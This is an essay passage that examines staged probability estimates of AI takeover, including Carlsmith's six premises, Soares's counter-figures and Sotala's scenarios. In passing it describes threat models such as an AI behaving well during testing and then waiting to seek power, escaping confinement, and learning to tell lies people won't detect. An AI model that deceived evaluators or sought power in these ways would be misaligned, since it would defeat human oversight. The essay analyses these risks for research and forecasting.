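*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven leading models on a related rule, the law of total probability, which the earlier calculations used to average over quiet and busy weeks. It reports that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models and that longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. Models were also more likely to be wrong on questions where they kept contradicting themselves.

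### Which checks help

Asking related questions together can remove contradictions between the answers. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about one stock's next-day return into a single request, GPT-OSS-120B's answers became almost perfectly coherent. That set contained "or" questions but no "and" questions linking different stocks or days, so the result may not extend to chains.

Probabilities that add up to 100% can also be wrong. Yousif and Keil had people divide 100% between drawing no red marble, exactly one, and two or more. On average, they gave drawing none 61.5%, when the true figure was 35.9%. Fischhoff's pictures of spinners didn't eliminate the errors either, nor did describing the spins one at a time. When the separate probabilities are known, as they are for marbles and spinners, the reliable way to avoid these errors is to calculate the answer.

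When they aren't known, a forecaster can estimate the whole directly, estimate it again from its parts, and investigate any difference. The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from AI. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each forecast made by a system based on GPT-5.1. Some were opposites, some were sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, and some were nested, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%. They then trained a small model to revise the answers together, using the reasoning behind each one.

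This cut the contradictions by 82% to 90% and the forecasting error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. Adjusting the numbers until they were consistent, with no further thought, cut it by 2.8%. Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same question cut it by 6.6%, so a forecaster who can't reconcile the reasons still gains from repeating the estimate. Yuan and colleagues did not test "and" and "or" questions directly, but the results suggest that a contradiction is most useful as a prompt to re-examine the reasons for each figure.

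Suppose a forecaster feels that the courier has a 40% chance of delivering the parcel, but multiplying the four 60% steps gives 13%. The two figures agree only if r, the share of the original plan's failures that the courier recovers from, is 31%. The forecaster can ask how the courier would recover from nearly a third of these failures. If no way comes to mind, the 40% may be too high, or the steps may be more likely to succeed together than multiplying them implies. The forecaster can also describe the routes and the obstacles in equal detail, then merge some entries on each list and estimate again. If the total changes a lot, support theory suggests that it depends partly on how the forecaster wrote the list.

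## What this changes in estimates of AI takeover

The much-discussed report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates the risk of AI takeover by multiplying six probabilities. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. The danger is that such systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and that people cannot take it back.

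The premises cover the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The short names in the table come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

| Premise | Probability | Does a takeover require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | Almost always |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | No, someone might build one out of curiosity |
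| Alignment Difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | No, people might make mistakes even if safe systems were easy to build |
| Power-Seeking: some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Almost always |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Yes, this is the takeover |
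| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No, this is a judgement about how bad a takeover would be |

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 5.1%. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

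### What replanning can raise

Possibility, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty mostly describe the world the AI systems would act in. A system can't look for another route unless someone has built it, and it has no reason to unless it has harmful goals.

Retries and alternative routes belong in the disempowerment premise. It covers all misaligned systems together, using any means and any number of attempts, so the 40% is already the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, by any route. A critic who thinks Carlsmith imagined too few routes should raise the 40% and leave the other figures alone. Even raising it to 100% would increase the overall estimate to only 12.8%, two and a half times the original.

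An AI system could also affect some of the earlier premises. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals would have a reason to behave well during testing so that people deploy it. It might then wait to seek power until it was less likely to be caught. If waiting made Power-Seeking certain as well as Disempowerment, the product would be 20%. That figure would depend almost entirely on whether people build such systems and whether unsafe ones are easier to build than safe ones.

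Carlsmith kept Disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of control of the world. His report discusses eleven factors that could help or limit a system seeking power, including hacking, money, human labour and new weapons. These factors are not independent routes to power, because most routes would need secrecy or a lot of computing power. A defence that denied a system either one would block many routes at once.

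### Routes outside the premises

The table shows that takeover doesn't strictly require every premise, so the product leaves some routes out. Carlsmith called it a lower bound for this reason and suggested adding a percentage point or two. In the courier notation, this means that r, the chance of success after something on the list has gone wrong, is about 1% to 2%.

A forum writer who examined the estimate in 2023 also thought that the missing routes mattered little, because most of the premises would probably be true if a takeover happened. The writer's main exception was Alignment Difficulty, since people might lose control to a large network of AI systems even if each system, taken alone, did what its makers wanted.

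The missing routes would greatly change the estimate only if they were much more likely than Carlsmith thought. Even if half of all takeovers happened without one of his premises being true, the total would be only about 10%.

The passage of time may matter more. In a later online exchange, one critic said the 5% estimate included only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Others replied that the premise required strong incentives to build a narrower class of system, and the critic accepted the correction. One of those who replied still gave the premise only 90% to 95%, since a different kind of system might be more competitive. Another offered to bet on a higher figure, because companies were plainly already trying to build such systems. Raising Incentives from 80% to 90% increases the product only from 5.1% to 5.8%. Treating both Possibility and Incentives as certain raises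 it to 9.9%, without adding any routes or retries.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave his own probabilities for a shorter version of the argument, from Carlsmith's appendix:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
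|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 5% | 77% | 17 |

The largest disagreement is over the last premise, which includes everything an adaptive AI system might do. Soares gave the 95% because he expected AI to go quickly from fairly harmless to able to kill everyone, so its first serious attempt would probably succeed. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get. These reasons have little to do with how many routes such a system could try.

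Soares suspected that Carlsmith's method had produced his answer. Multiplying probabilities near 50% gives about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures.

If that were the whole explanation, cutting the argument from six premises to three should have raised Carlsmith's total eightfold, but both versions gave about 5%. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. Soares's quick guesses gave 69% with six premises and 77% with three. He took the gap as a sign that he too had adjusted the later probabilities too little.

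Carlsmith replied that some arguments do depend on many things going a certain way, and that a good list should show how many. His example was someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them, which is unlikely however it is worded. He thought that an argument for AI catastrophe needed at least two separate claims (that capable AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result), and that three was close to the minimum.

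### Judgements that go together

The 2023 forum writer thought the main fault of staged estimates was weak conditioning. As evidence, the writer compared the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to its premises. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. The writer warned against relying heavily on this result, since all 15 correlations came from the same small group of reviewers.

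Even a firm correlation would show only that some reviewers were more pessimistic throughout, not that any one reviewer had conditioned badly. The correlation still matters to a reader who isn't sure which reviewer to believe.

Suppose a reader gives a 90% chance that Carlsmith's three probabilities are right and a 10% chance that Soares's are. The correct combined estimate is 12%, found by multiplying each person's figures together and then averaging the products (0.9 × 4.6% + 0.1 × 77%). Averaging the figures for each premise first and then multiplying gives only 7.6%. If the first two premises come true, the reader's confidence in Soares should rise from 10% to 28%, because he thought them more likely than Carlsmith did. The courier's estimate changes in the same way, since each success is evidence that the week is quiet.

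In this example, giving Soares a one-in-ten chance of being right adds about seven percentage points to Carlsmith's estimate, compared with the one or two that Carlsmith added for missing routes. If Carlsmith's figures already allow for the possibility that Soares is right, this correction counts the same doubt twice.

Carlsmith observed in 2023 that how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when capable AI arrives. But a forecaster can still learn about one from the other, because if several surprising predictions from the same people come true, their next one deserves more trust, even from someone who still finds their reasons unconvincing. Carlsmith also cited a theorem that an idealised reasoner who keeps seeing statements from one simple source confirmed will become nearly certain of the next. The theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many statements, so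 it gives little guidance on how much to update after two or three.

### Many scenarios with the same requirements

Other writers start from the number of ways AI could cause a disaster. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala argues that people have paid too much attention to a single story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes its makers and takes over the world.

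An AI could take over without being superintelligent or escaping confinement. It might need only one dangerous skill, such as designing biological weapons or manipulating people. Its makers might release it to make money, or because they believed it was safe. A company might also keep an AI officially confined but follow its advice so consistently that the AI was in control anyway. These possibilities are useful corrections to a list of required steps because they show that some of the steps have alternatives.

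Sotala sorts the possibilities by the AI's advantage over humanity, the source of its abilities, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several. Choosing one entry from each group gives 324 combinations. He gives no probabilities, and a forecaster can infer very little about the total probability from the number of combinations, because they all require an AI that is capable enough and willing to act against people's interests.

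Many of the combinations are also not takeovers. Sotala includes a "major strategic advantage", enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. In one scenario, several weak AIs attack because a stronger rival might act first, and people contain them after terrible damage. Rivals make waiting less attractive, just as a likely transfer to another prison gave the prisoner a reason to try escaping now. Such early attacks would be less likely to succeed and more likely to warn people of the danger.

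A critic may ask which route an AI would take. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that as an AI becomes more capable, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it wants. Their example is the chess program Stockfish 17, whose human opponent can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

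The logic is sound, because an agent can be very likely to succeed by some route even if each route is unlikely to work. But people are confident about Stockfish because they have seen chess programs beat people many times, under fixed rules and from equal starting positions. Nobody has a comparable record of contests for control of the world. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls chess a poor model and suggests that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to control fully, however clever they are. An AI could still win without full control if it could correct its mistakes faster than people could respond. The chess analogy therefore gives some reason to raise the Disempowerment estimate, but no reason to raise the chance that an AI would want to take over.

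Thorstad questions that last condition. Power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power however much that harms others. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that the leading arguments, including several theorems, don't show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe.

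Some of the usual evidence for harmful goals comes from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on a wide range of human knowledge are less likely to make such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an older chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad's broader argument shows a gap in the case for harmful goals but does not show that they are unlikely. Still, a reader who lowered Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 10% because of it would cut Carlsmith's product to 1.3%, regardless of how many routes the systems had.

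### When survival is the long list

In the comments on Carlsmith, Soares also reversed the calculation by listing what humanity needs to survive. His example had three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be reasonable might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He offered the figures only to show how much the estimate depends on which outcome is split into a long list of requirements.

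Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three requirements were missing, since less competent researchers might still solve an easy problem. The chance of surviving in that case corresponds to r in the courier example. If it were 30%, humanity's total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%, about twice the original figure.

In 2022 Soares published a longer list of things that had to go right and put the chance of AI ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He anticipated the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the requirements were correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and that a very good technical solution might make political coordination unnecessary. However long the list was, the chance of survival could not be lower than the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

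As with the courier's quiet and busy weeks, this correlation makes the chance that everything goes right higher than the product of the separate chances. Soares still expected humanity to fall short, citing the US government's poor response to COVID-19. A low probability of competence should rest on evidence of that kind rather than on the length of the list. One commenter also objected that the model left out the premise that an early rogue AI would be able to defeat humanity. Without that premise, people might survive even if everything on the list went wrong.

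A later fictional dialogue raises the same problem. A pessimist argues that two dozen things may change once AI systems become stronger than people, and that engineers can't prepare for all of them correctly on the first try. The other character asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If engineers had an independent 95% chance of handling each change, they would have only a 29% chance of handling all 24. A 90% chance of handling them all would require 99.6% for each, which sounds absurdly confident. But an image generator also has to get hands, birds and colours right, and such programs exist because the same training helps with all of these.

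One reader replied by describing a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The same reader suggested looking at how developers had dealt with less serious problems. Developers who had repeatedly noticed problems only after they occurred would probably miss the next one too, but there would be more reason to trust them with a dangerous problem if they had prevented the earlier ones. Forecasters can observe this record, whereas a long list of dangers or safeguards doesn't by itself give them anything to observe.

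### People can retry too

Humanity is also an adaptive agent. Carlsmith expects that people would often notice an AI system seeking power and stop it, and that a frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. People could also use safer AI systems to detect and resist dangerous ones.

Each failed takeover attempt therefore gives people a chance to stop the systems involved, and it may lead them to change how they build and use AI. In terms of the earlier prison example, both would raise d, the chance that a failure is final. But people can keep correcting their mistakes only until an attempt succeeds, because a permanent takeover would end their chances to do so, just as a permanent shutdown would end the AI systems' chances to try again.

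Correcting an AI after a small failure may also teach it the wrong lesson. Carlsmith warns that punishing an AI for lying might teach it to tell only lies that people won't detect. More capable systems would be better at judging which attempts would fail, so incidents could become rarer either because the systems were safer or because they were more careful. A drop in incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety, as would a long gap between attacks by patient attackers.

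Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how people would respond to a clear warning. Soares described COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that the world would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked strong reactions. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such an attack might be enough, but thought it unlikely that an AI could kill so many people without being able to kill everyone.

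A recent dispute shows what happens when a forecast gives humanity several chances to recover. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Harms restated the estimate in five stages, and the blogger agreed with the wording:

| How humanity might avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works, given that the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|
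| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% |
| Newer methods make it safe | 70% |
| A frightening incident leads to a shutdown and a worldwide ban until researchers solve the problem | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Most of these factors represent fallbacks for people, so the main danger is overestimating how independent they are. Harms argued that Bentham's Bulldog had counted some methods twice, because reinforcement learning appeared both in ordinary training and among the newer methods. If the failure of ordinary training halved the chance that the newer methods would work, from 70% to 35%, the estimate would rise to 5.6%.

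The AI's alternatives belong in the last stage of this estimate, which already gives it an 80% chance of winning. Raising that chance to 100% would increase the overall risk only from 2.6% to 3.2%. Showing that humanity's defences would fail together could raise the estimate far more than thinking of new ways for an AI to attack.

Harms also disputed the 60% chance of a shutdown and ban, arguing that it requires five things to happen. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, which would raise the overall risk to 4.4%. But this calculation treats the five as independent, the same weakness Harms found in the original estimate. A government frightened enough to join a fight against AI would also be more likely to support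 a ban afterwards. The ban also doesn't have to be permanent if researchers can use the time to make AI safe.

Harms had other objections that don't depend on multiplying stages. Governments might respond to a disaster by racing to build powerful AI themselves, so a warning could increase the danger. One hostile system might also be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most AI was safe. Harms preferred an estimate with only two stages, whether people build superintelligent AI and whether it turns out well if they do. This gives a forecaster less room to lower the estimate by adding stages, but as Carlsmith warns, a short list can make it hard to see how many things a conclusion depends on.

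### A worked example with invented numbers

The following calculation combines shared conditions, alternative routes and the chance of final failure. All the inputs are invented, and the result is not a forecast.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity and, if they do, a 30% chance that some of those in use have goals that would lead them to attempt a takeover. Every route to takeover requires both, so the chance of takeover can't exceed 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%.

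The systems have three routes and try them one at a time. Each route has a 30% chance of success if humanity's defences are weak and 5% if they are strong, and the two cases are equally likely. For a given strength of defences, the routes succeed or fail independently. After each failure, people have a 50% chance of permanently preventing further attempts.

With weak defences, an attempt fails and leaves the systems free to try again with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The chance that one of the three routes succeeds is therefore:

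0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.35² × 0.3 = 44%

The same calculation for strong defences gives 8.5%. The average of the two is 26%, and multiplying by the 24% for the shared conditions gives a 6.3% chance of takeover.

A forecaster who considered only one route would get 4.2%. One who gave each route that 4.2% chance and treated all three as independent would get 12%, because this ignores both the shared conditions and the possibility that a failure is final. The next table changes the original inputs one row at a time:

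| Change | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.3% |
| Unlimited routes | 6.7% |
| 10% of failures are final | 8.8% |
| 90% of failures are final | 4.5% |
| Defences are certain to be weak | 10.6% |
| Defences are certain to be strong | 2.0% |
| 10% chance of harmful goals | 2.1% |
| 60% chance of harmful goals | 12.6% |
| 80% chance of weak defences if the systems have harmful goals | 8.9% |
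| Unlimited routes, and no failure is final | 24% |

Adding unlimited routes barely changes the estimate if half of all failures are final, but changes it a great deal if none are. With no final failures, the systems eventually succeed whenever both shared conditions hold. The row with an 80% chance of weak defences allows for the possibility that developers who carelessly miss harmful goals also neglect security.

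People who accept this model can still disagree widely. A pessimist might put sufficient capability at 95%, harmful goals at 90% and weak defences at 90%, and expect only 10% of failures to be final. The chance of takeover is then 48%, compared with 24% for a single route. An optimist might keep capability at 80% but put harmful goals at 10% and weak defences at 20%, and expect 90% of failures to be final. The chance is then 0.9%, compared with 0.8% for a single route. The ability to switch routes doubles the pessimist's estimate but raises the optimist's by less than a tenth.
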